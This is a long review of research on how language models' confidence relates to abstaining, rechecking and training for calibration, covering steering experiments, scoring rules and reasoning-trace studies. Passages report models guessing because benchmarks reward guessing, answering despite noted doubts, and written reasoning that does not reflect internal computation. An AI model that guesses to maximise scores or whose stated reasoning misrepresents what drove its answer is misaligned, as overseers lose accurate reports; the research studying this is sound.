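The researchers asked for a rating only after the reasoning had ended. They did not test whether a confidence signal that arises partway through the reasoning makes a model go back and check a step. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use such a signal for backtracking, but the models in that study answered without reasoning first.

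The largest model in any of the interventions on confidence had 27 billion parameters. Frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much more capable, and outsiders can't run the same experiments on them. Long answers are another problem, whatever the model's size. An essay may contain dozens of claims, and a signal at its end could reflect the model's overall confidence without indicating which claim is wrong.

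## Experiments in which models may decline to answer

Abstention is the simplest choice that could depend on a model's confidence. The model chooses once, at a known point, and researchers can record its confidence before offering the option to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a four-phase experiment of this kind.

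The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. The researchers gave each question four options, the right answer and three wrong ones that ranged from similar to unrelated. They used 1,000 questions to recalibrate the models' token confidence by temperature scaling and another 1,000 for the experiment.

### Adding an option to abstain

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options and was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded its token confidence in the chosen option, then showed the model its answer in a separate prompt and asked for its verbal confidence. In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option that let the model decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them and was right on 69.1% of the rest.

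It tended to decline the questions on which its token confidence had been low in the first phase. To estimate how much confidence it needed before answering, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b × confidence)))

The curve passes through 50% where confidence equals a / b. At this implied abstention threshold, the model is equally likely to answer and to decline. The researchers' version also accounted for the difficulty of each question.

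| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined | Right on the rest | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The fourth column is calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it declined only 4% of the questions. Their conclusions therefore apply to models that decline questions when given the option.

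GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the others. With confidence as the only predictor, the published values of a and b are 2.746 and 4.871, which give a threshold of 56%. Adding difficulty hardly improved the fit, so it should not have moved the threshold as far as 77%. For the other three models, the published values reproduce the thresholds in the table.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, but it still left most of the variation unexplained. The curve's pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

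Abstention also raised accuracy less than it could have. If GPT-4o's answers had stayed the same in both phases, it would have declined 63% of the questions it got wrong and 53% of those it got right. Its token confidence in the first phase had an AUROC of 0.746 for distinguishing right from wrong answers. If the confidences of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance, answering only the 434 questions with the highest token confidence would have given an accuracy of about 82%.

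The prompt may explain part of this gap. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and told the model to choose "5" if it saw no clearly correct answer. GPT-4o may sometimes have chosen "5" to mean "none of these" instead of "I don't know".

### Steering the model towards or away from abstention

The second phase shows that low confidence and abstention are correlated, but not that one causes the other. In the third phase, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt. They tested this on 500 questions not used to find the steering direction.

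Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. Steering strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering strongly towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Between these two conditions, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from a third to nearly all, while its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Because of how the researchers found the direction, it might make option 5 more or less attractive without changing how sure Gemma is of its answer. For each question, they subtracted Gemma's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer. They then took the difference in average activations between 25 questions where this gap was large and 25 where it was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, but its confidence in abstaining averaged 0.12 in one group and 0.27 in the other.

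The researchers replied with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each possible route. One route was a shift of confidence between abstaining and the best answer. The other was a change in the decision rule, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same confidence in the best answer. They estimated that shifted confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect and a changed decision rule for 26.2%. Allowing for question difficulty raised the first figure to 71.0%.

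This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the measure of shifted confidence includes the probability of abstaining. Suppose Gemma gives its best answer a probability of 0.40, abstaining 0.30 and the other three answers 0.30 in total. An intervention that only doubles the weight on abstaining changes these to about 0.31, 0.46 and 0.23. Gemma now abstains, although the probabilities of the four answers relative to one another are the same as before. The analysis would still count this as a shift of confidence from the best answer to abstaining. Because the software always picked the most likely option, Gemma abstained exactly when abstaining had a higher probability than every answer, so any steering that changed its choice had to produce such a shift.

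The experiment shows that a direction inside Gemma controls abstention. To test whether that direction represents confidence, researchers could derive it from the first phase, when the model had no option to abstain, or check whether steering with it also changes the model's verbal confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues derived it from the second phase because steering usually works best when the direction comes from the same kind of prompt as the one being steered.

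### Telling the model how confident to be

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to silently estimate its chance of being right, answer if the estimate was above a threshold, and otherwise choose "5" to ask a more knowledgeable model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

All four models declined more often at higher thresholds, and each was still more likely to decline when its token confidence in the first phase had been low. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to declining where the threshold equals its confidence. At 80% confidence, however, the models were equally likely to answer or decline at lower thresholds: 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. The switch was also gradual. Raising the threshold 31 points from that level increased GPT-4o's chance of declining only from 50% to 73%.

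Gemma needed a different prompt because, with the original wording, it declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the effect wasn't specific to the chosen wording. Anyone who tested only the original prompt would have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow a threshold.

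Because this phase changed the instruction and not the model's confidence, it provides good evidence that an instruction can change when these models abstain, but again only correlational evidence of a link between confidence and abstention.

### The part played by verbal confidence

Verbal confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the first phase, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60 for the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. Yet verbal confidence helped predict which questions the models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence and the features of the question. For GPT-4o in the second phase, adding verbal confidence raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215.

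Kumaran, Daw and colleagues take this as a sign that abstention depends partly on a second-order evaluation. This interpretation fits the evidence that Gemma forms its verbal confidence from activations just after its answer. But a general tendency to be cautious about certain subjects could also lower verbal confidence and make abstention more likely, even if the model doesn't evaluate the particular answer.

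After the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence, Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase still predicted whether it would later abstain (AUROC 0.77). The researchers could not identify the additional information in the activations, but it was apparently not knowledge of the right answer. When they trained a probe to predict correctness from the same activations, what it detected beyond the two kinds of confidence predicted abstention barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

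### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often answer when unsure because developers train and evaluate them in ways that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines to answer those 40, but if it guesses, it scores 70 on average and makes 30 errors. A developer comparing the two scores would prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give a little.

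OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, adds that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The explanation is based on incentives, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under different grading rules. The tendency to guess can also change with the prompt, since GPT-4o declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions when a prompt encouraged caution.

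Their proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the prompt and penalise wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score, and so is better than declining, only when the model's chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. The paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2.

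Other researchers have stated the same rule with different numbers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so at t = 0.75 a right answer earns 0.25 and a wrong one loses 0.75. A later version by Kalai and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. All three versions have the same threshold for answering, although a model might respond differently to each wording.

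Applying the rule to GPT-4o's results shows why no single rate of abstention is best. The prompts in those phases did not mention a penalty, so this tests only how useful GPT-4o's choices would have been if one had applied.

| GPT-4o's behaviour on 1,000 questions | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 274 | −452 |
| Declines 56.6% | 166 | −102 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 |

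With the smaller penalty, GPT-4o would have scored higher by answering every question. With the larger one, abstaining saved it 350 points, but it would have scored higher still by declining every question. To choose well under both penalties, a model would have to change its behaviour when the penalty changed.

### Do models respond to stated penalties?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ten models kept answering under penalties of up to 100 points and were no more selective when the penalty was large. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either.

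*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the rule of Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated the threshold and the score for abstaining. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 questions that the models declined to answer.

| Prompt | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
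|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule and the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, but raising the threshold did not. Where abstention was already above 90%, it had little room to rise. But four other models given the same line declined between 38% and 66% of the questions, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

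Moon also looked for contradictory choices. If a model's chance of being right on a question stays the same, it should never decline the question at a low threshold but answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models did this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one did it on 40%.

Moon tested whether the models could apply a threshold when they didn't have to estimate their own accuracy, by telling them the chance that a proposed answer was right and asking whether to give it or abstain. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, for example, is worth giving at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but a higher threshold hardly changed how often they declined to give their own answers, where they had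 to estimate the chance themselves.

Frontier models may respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

For larger models too, how a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stakes. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA's questions about little-known subjects. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess to see what it had withheld. When they simply told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions. It withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right.

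Their own prompt asked for verbal confidence, gave principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and stated a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability p of being right satisfies 2p − 1 > 0.4, so p must be above 70%. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and was right on 64.5% of those. It therefore averaged 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining. With the simpler prompt, which mentioned no payoffs, it would have scored 0.45.

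Zong and colleagues nonetheless found that announcing a reward for abstaining improved the models' choices more than any other part of their prompt. Moon suggests this fits the flat rates in the other tests if models respond to whether abstaining earns anything, but much less to how much.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon recalibrated P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, and had the program show only answers above the threshold. The program showed 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, it scored better than the "I abstain" prompt for all 12 models. But when Moon recalibrated on trivia questions and applied the result to PopQA, the program scored worse than that prompt at 0.75. The program always followed the threshold, but the quality of its decisions depended on how good the confidence estimates were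 on the new questions.

### Why declining differs from checking

A model that declines at the right times may still be poor at deciding when to check an answer or reason further. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being right about an obscure person's birthday and the same chance with the product of two large numbers. If errors carry the same penalty, it should decline both or neither. But recalculating the product could correct a mistake, while rereading the birthday probably could not. The value of a check depends on the chance that it will correct an error, and abstention experiments don't measure that chance.

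When a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a model can't raise its score by declining, but it can by correcting a mistake before giving its final answer. Training for high scores could therefore produce a model that rarely declines but checks its work well. So the persistent guessing in these experiments doesn't show that models' confidence has no effect on whether they check their work.

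The choice also takes a different form in reasoning models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues asked for a single number without written reasoning, and their prompts listed abstention as an option. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and at any point it could continue, go back or stop without being given a list of options. The researchers leave open whether confidence triggers backtracking in these models, and whether steering would work when uncertainty is spread over a long piece of reasoning.

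An experiment could study both kinds of choice by letting a model answer, decline, or check its answer for a stated penalty. The questions would include pairs on which the model is equally confident but only one answer is easy to correct. A model that used confidence alone would treat both questions in a pair alike, but it would check the correctable answer more often if it also estimated whether checking would help.

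## Whether reasoning models check more when they are likely to be wrong

Reasoning models often check their work without being told to. After reaching an answer, a model may write "Wait, let me check" and go through the problem again. These checks help most when the answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers have examined models' written reasoning to see whether models check more in such cases, and have compared the length of that reasoning with the models' stated confidence.

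### Rechecks after a first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each line where a trace gave a candidate answer, and human raters accepted 94% of its marks in a sample of 100 traces. The researchers treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a recheck and compared the two answers.

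Over 90% of rechecks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These shares don't show how well the models detect errors, because a recheck of a right answer should leave it unchanged. If a model rechecked 100 answers, 80 of them right, and corrected a quarter of the wrong ones, only 5% of its rechecks would correct anything. The repair rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a recheck corrects, is more informative. Kang and colleagues found repair rates between 3.6% and 5.9% per recheck in two small models they had trained on another model's reasoning. With the penalty of 0.05 per recheck from the earlier example, a recheck with a 5% repair rate would have no net benefit on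 average, even if the answer was certain to be wrong. Stronger models may repair more, since these two solved only about 26% and 44% of the problems.

Reasoning training seems to improve a model's first answer much more than its rechecks. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers became 7.7 points more accurate in the smaller model and 4.6 points in the larger one, while the accuracy gained from rechecking grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They also tried to teach error correction directly by varying the share of training examples in which a recheck fixed a mistake, from 0% to 100%, but the models did not correct their mistakes more often.

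### Easy problems and hard problems

Kang and colleagues also found that the models rechecked more often on easier problems. If doubt prompted the rechecks, one would expect the opposite. They compared whole sets of problems, such as Math500, on which the best models score above 95%, and AIME, a much harder competition.

In another experiment, they used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it had written a first candidate answer. The tokens this saved are roughly those the model would have spent on rechecks.

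| Problem set | Tokens per problem, full reasoning | Tokens saved by stopping | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 5,755 | 2,843 (49%) | 3.0 |
| AMC | 13,279 | 4,847 (37%) | 3.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 14,633 | 4,154 (28%) | 3.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 18,962 | 5,445 (29%) | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 22,998 | 5,334 (23%) | 5.8 |

Rechecks made up a larger share of the text on Math500 than on AIME, but the model used almost twice as many tokens for rechecks on AIME. It also wrote far more before its first answer on AIME. So the claim that rechecks are more common on easy problems holds for this model when they are measured by share of text, but not by number of tokens. On every set, stopping early reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points per thousand tokens saved.

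If models check more on hard sets than on easy ones, they may be recognising competition problems rather than responding to their own errors. According to Ackerman, people accept lower confidence as time passes, and models might recheck less after a long attempt for the same reason. Kang and colleagues collected 32 traces for each AIME problem, enough to compare rechecks after right and wrong first answers to the same problem.

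They trained a classifier to predict from a problem's wording whether a recheck would help, and let the model continue to a third candidate answer when it predicted yes. Compared with always stopping at the first answer, this recovered 0.9 of the 3.8 points lost on average and used 813 more tokens per problem. That is 1.1 points per thousand tokens, against 0.8 for rechecks in general. The advantage is small, and some of it may arise because a model's first rechecks help more than its later ones.

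### Checks of single steps

A model can also check a step before it has reached any answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to split 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and debating questions into steps and to label how each step related to earlier ones. The traces averaged 19.1 checks of single steps and 6.1 checks of the final answer.

In one trace, a model adding up the weight of a chemical group wrote 16 + 13 = 31, then "Wait", and then 16 + 29 = 45. When models explicitly corrected a step like this, 84% of the new steps were correct, compared with 64% of the steps they replaced. The new steps were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% versus 5%).

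Some of the 64% of replaced steps that were judged correct may have rested on earlier mistakes, because the judge, another language model, assessed whether each step followed from the steps it drew on. The two figures cover only checks that led to a correction, so they don't measure how many errors the models missed.

These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues because the two studies count different things. Suppose a model corrects the weight to 45, gives its answer, and then works out the answer twice more and gets the same result. Lee and colleagues would count a successful correction. Kang and colleagues would count two rechecks that changed nothing, and the correction would appear in their data only as a more accurate first answer. Early checks also remove the errors that a model can detect most easily, leaving harder ones in its first answer, so a low repair rate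 after that answer doesn't mean that the earlier checks were poor.

Lee and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence that models express more doubt about steps that are wrong. Models often comment on their own steps, with phrases such as "Looks good" or "but I am not sure". On the mathematics and science questions, steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the comment was positive, 66.2% when it was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. Some of the difference may arise because harder problems produce both more errors and more doubt.

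A model doesn't have to correct every mistake to reach the right answer. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps played no part in the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. A model should therefore concentrate its checks on the steps its answer depends on, and counting checks and errors isn't enough to tell whether a model does this.

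### Superficial checks

Many of the checks that reasoning models make after an answer repeat the earlier reasoning without looking for a cause of error. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined such checks in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, but all five changes were to the answer's format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

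The amount of checking was also a poor sign of error. In the data that a language model labelled, which was most of it, steps that reviewed earlier reasoning took up only 1.8 percentage points more of the trace when the final answer was wrong than when it was right. In the smaller sample that people labelled, the estimate was too uncertain to establish even the direction of the difference.

Reasoning models do sometimes make more useful checks. In one geometry problem, DeepSeek-R1 detected that the coordinates it was using gave a triangle an area of 81, although the problem gave the area of part of that triangle as 288. It identified the coordinates as being only for drawing the figure and started again without them. Chen and colleagues found that models rarely identified the source of a contradiction.

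To test whether the models could correct their errors when prompted, the researchers took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after that answer and used instructions and examples to make the model look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers. Any second attempt might have corrected some of these, but the result suggests that the models can correct many of the errors they leave uncorrected.

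However, all 62 answers were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would turn right answers into wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87% of the AIME problems in the study. If the instructions corrected 69% of its wrong answers but changed more than about a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones, using them on every problem would lower its accuracy. They are useful only with a signal that shows which answers to reconsider. The newer model MiniMax-M2 monitored its reasoning more effectively, so the results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may not apply to current models.

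Models can also discard a correct answer that is already in their reasoning. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave models 201 Japanese children's riddles, which depend on puns and other wordplay. When a model answered incorrectly, the researchers checked whether the correct answer appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Wrong answers | Right answer appeared in the reasoning |
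|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 172 | 9 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140 | 35 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 48 (31%) |
| Grok 4 | 122 | 48 (39%) |

If Grok 4 had recognised the right answer every time it appeared, its accuracy would have risen from 37% to 62%. The 62% is an upper limit because the search was for literal matches and would have counted a word the model mentioned without proposing it as the solution. A riddle's solution may also be harder to recognise than an equation's, which a model can test by substituting it back in.

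### Facts and unfamiliar arithmetic

A model should check a sum more than a half-remembered fact, because it can recalculate the sum but has no way to work out the fact. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) tested small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's larger models. The test questions covered capital cities and sums in unusual number bases.

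By default, the models tended to reason at length about capitals, which lowered their accuracy, and to solve arithmetic questions without checking their work, though checking would have helped. The researchers changed this by choosing the first word of the reasoning. Starting with "Okay" usually led a model to revisit its steps, while "To" led to a short, direct solution. Forcing the longer style on the arithmetic questions improved performance by up to 60%.

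For example, one model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7, where a column that reaches seven carries over to the next. By default, it worked out each column correctly but then combined the digits wrongly and answered 116. When its reasoning began with "Okay", it also converted the numbers to ordinary ones (48 + 35 = 83), converted the result back and gave the right answer, 146. The same opening led another model to a wrong answer about the capital of Greece. It answered "Athens" when its reasoning began with "The", but after "Okay" it recalled that Athens was the capital, reconsidered repeatedly and answered Thessaloniki.

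This shows that the first word can determine how much a model checks, even before the model has produced an answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models choose between the two styles using superficial cues, because their training examples included both but rarely showed why one suited a problem. In a simpler experiment, they trained two models on puzzle solutions that began with an unexplained choice between two paths. By the end of training, the models were highly confident in the path they took whether it was right or wrong, so they had no useful signal for when to turn back.

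These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers picked two kinds of question on which the default style was likely to fail. Larger models may match their reasoning to the question better.

### Confidence and the length of reasoning

Cao and colleagues had nine models rate their chances of success before and after attempting a problem. Low ratings did not consistently go with longer reasoning, and the results differed between developers. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they had given a high rating, as one would expect if confidence limited their effort, but several open models wrote more. Each model attempted only 100 problems, and the groups with the highest and lowest ratings contained 30 problems each, so the pattern for any single model is uncertain.

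The ratings given before solving are the better test of control, because the later ratings came after the reasoning had ended and could not have affected its length. A long, difficult attempt could, however, have lowered the later rating. The earlier ratings are still an imperfect test, because a model that used tokens well wouldn't always write most when its confidence was lowest. More reasoning might not help on a problem where the model had no way to start, and the best use of tokens might be on problems where it was uncertain but had a promising approach.

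OpenAI's models automatically use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, but they might do so by recognising simple kinds of task, without estimating whether a particular answer is right.

### Letting a program decide when to retry

Cao and colleagues built a retry program for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that shows what a model might gain if its effort did follow its ratings. They used 100 separate problems to fit a rule for deciding from the two ratings whether to accept an answer. If the program rejected the answer, Sonnet had to try a different method. It saw its previous answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning. At the end, a fresh copy of the model chose among the attempts without seeing the ratings.

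The program made Sonnet more accurate but raised the average cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. The last column of the table shows each method's extra cost divided by its gain in accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost of each additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | $0.29 | |
| Sonnet criticises its answer and may revise it | 52.4% | $0.45 | $4 |
| Adding "Wait" to prolong the reasoning | 51.5% | $0.67 | $12 |
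| Retry program | 56.9% | $0.78 | $6 |
| Four attempts, a separate scoring model picks one | 49.8% | $1.32 | $69 |
| Four attempts, a language model gives the final answer | 53.7% | $1.42 | $21 |

The retry program had the highest accuracy, but self-criticism added correct answers at a lower cost. Switching from self-criticism to the retry program cost about $7 for each additional correct answer. In self-criticism, Sonnet judged whether its own answer might be wrong, so it can make some use of its own uncertainty when prompted to.

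The gains were largest on problems where Sonnet's first confidence rating was low, so more effort could still help when confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the low-rated problems and from 36% to 55% on the middle group, but fell from 67% to 64% on the high-rated ones. The result for the high-rated problems is weaker evidence about the value of retrying, because the program gave them far fewer attempts.

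The program combines selective retries, feedback on earlier attempts and a final choice, so its overall gain doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. In the comparison on 100 problems, random retries were almost as accurate as selective ones, but the ratings did identify answers that needed no further work. When the fitted rule stopped the program after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the program stopped at random.

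Better choices about when to stop had little effect on accuracy because further attempts rarely helped on these problems. Sonnet solved 44% of them on its first attempt and 53% in at least one of four attempts, so even a perfect choice among the four would have raised accuracy by only 9 points. Thompson and Johnson's participants similarly thought longer about the right problems without becoming much more accurate.

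The ratings also did not help in choosing between attempts at the same problem. Taking the highest-rated of four attempts gave an accuracy of 44%, the same as taking the first. Ratings of different attempts at one problem were nearly identical, with a typical standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.27 across problems. They seem to reflect mainly how hard the problem is for Sonnet, which makes them useful for deciding how much effort to put into each problem.

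### Errors in reading an image

More reasoning may do little to correct errors caused by misreading the input. Cao and colleagues' program eliminated 23% and 39% of Sonnet's errors on the two sets of problems without images, but only 8% on R-Bench-V, a set of problems with images. Within R-Bench-V, it eliminated 20% of the errors on physics problems, 6% on counting and 4% on games. Sonnet was much less accurate on counting and games without the program, so this comparison alone doesn't show that misreading the images caused the difference.

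*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about images, classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. It attributed 53% of the failures to visual perception, 41% to not inferring something that wasn't directly visible, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single cause was missing a decisive visual cue.

If a model sees five objects in a picture of six, it can check its arithmetic repeatedly and find nothing wrong. It has to examine the image again. Asking other models may not help either. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause, so agreement between models would often make the wrong answer look more reliable.

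### A fast model that watches the reasoning

In *SOMA*, Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to decide when to interrupt a model's reasoning. They paired two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models with Jev, a fast model that returns a probability instead of text. About every 256 tokens, the reasoning paused and Jev estimated the probability that a given statement described it. One statement was that the model had reached a final answer and kept verifying it without naming a specific concern.

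The program adds up this evidence in a running score S, which starts at zero:

S ← max(0, S + ln(p / (1 − p)))

A probability above 0.5 raises the score and one below 0.5 lowers it. When the score first rises above zero, the program inserts a reminder to consider whether the checks are useful and resets the score. If the score then reaches a threshold, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer. With a threshold of 1.5, probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 after the reminder would give scores of 0.85, 1.25 and 2.10, so the program would end the reasoning at the third pause. If the first probability were 0.3, the score would stay at zero and the model would continue reasoning.

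This reduced the number of tokens by 36% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for a version of Llama, while their average accuracy rose slightly (from 91.0% to 91.3% and from 84.4% to 84.8%). The count leaves out Jev's work. Many of the checks that the program cut short were apparently unnecessary. But Jev judged only whether the model was repeating itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models checked more when they were wrong.

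A second version of the program detected when a model had identified missing or contradictory information in a question but was still trying to answer it. In one case, Qwen3-8B immediately identified that a fraction in the question was incomplete, yet continued for 6,148 tokens and answered by making an assumption. With the program, it declined after 1,392 tokens. The share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-8B declined rose from 70.5% to 87.2%, and Llama's rose from 38.2% to 59.4%. Both models also declined more answerable questions, with Qwen3-8B's share rising from 2.4% to 8.0% and Llama's from 2.1% to 4.8%.

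Reminders alone had little effect on how often the models abstained. On a smaller set of questions, they raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate from 72% to 74% and lowered Llama's from 36% to 32%. Most of the improvement came when the program ended the reasoning and wrote the refusal itself. So these models could write down a valid doubt, receive a prompt to reconsider, and still not abstain.

### Checks that the text doesn't show

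A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what it computes. For example, Gemma 3 27B's activations just after an answer carry a signal about its errors, before the model has written any assessment of that answer. A model could use such a signal to change its next step without writing "Wait", and a reader would see only a correct step. With closed models, readers may also see only a summary of the reasoning.

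Lee and colleagues tested whether the connections between steps in the text match how the steps affect one another inside a model. They used an existing method that hides one step from the model and measures how much the probabilities of a later step change. If the later step relies on the hidden one, those probabilities should change a lot. On AIME problems solved by QwQ, these measurements identified the connections in the text little better than a rule that linked each step to the ones just before it.

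They conclude that the text does not reflect the causal connections in the model. The method may account for part of this mismatch, because the distance between two steps adds noise to its measurements. Either way, a sentence that appears to check an earlier step may depend little on that step, and a step that the text never mentions again may still influence the answer.

Text that looks like checking may also have no effect on the answer. While preparing training data, Kang and colleagues cut off reasoning at a candidate answer and had the same model finish its response. It gave that answer in more than 99.5% of cases. They used only traces that ended with the correct answer and contained it more than six times, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases in which a model is still undecided.

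## What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

A model's activations can hold more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. Researchers have tried three main ways of training models to close this gap.

In the simplest method, researchers ask the model thousands of questions, mark each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and fine-tune the model or train a separate classifier to predict the marks. Although each mark is only 0 or 1, the expected squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the probability that the answer is right.

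Another method has the model attempt each question several times, then trains it to state a confidence that matches the results. After training, the model can state this confidence without repeated attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and a confidence, and receives a reward that depends on both. Training then makes it more likely to produce outputs similar to those that earned high rewards.

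### Training without examples of doubt

Cacioli preregistered a plan and success criteria, then used repeated attempts to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. The model attempted 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct attempts set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Unlike measuring agreement among sampled answers, this method requires an answer key, so a wrong answer repeated ten times gets a target of 5%.

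Under the registered plan, the model trained only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. After this training, AUROC on 1,000 new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The model gave near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time. The filter had removed most of the low confidence targets, so the model could fit the training data well by always stating 95% confidence.

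After seeing the first result, Cacioli switched to training on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control that used the same answers with shuffled confidence targets, AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. However, the model now reported almost only two confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
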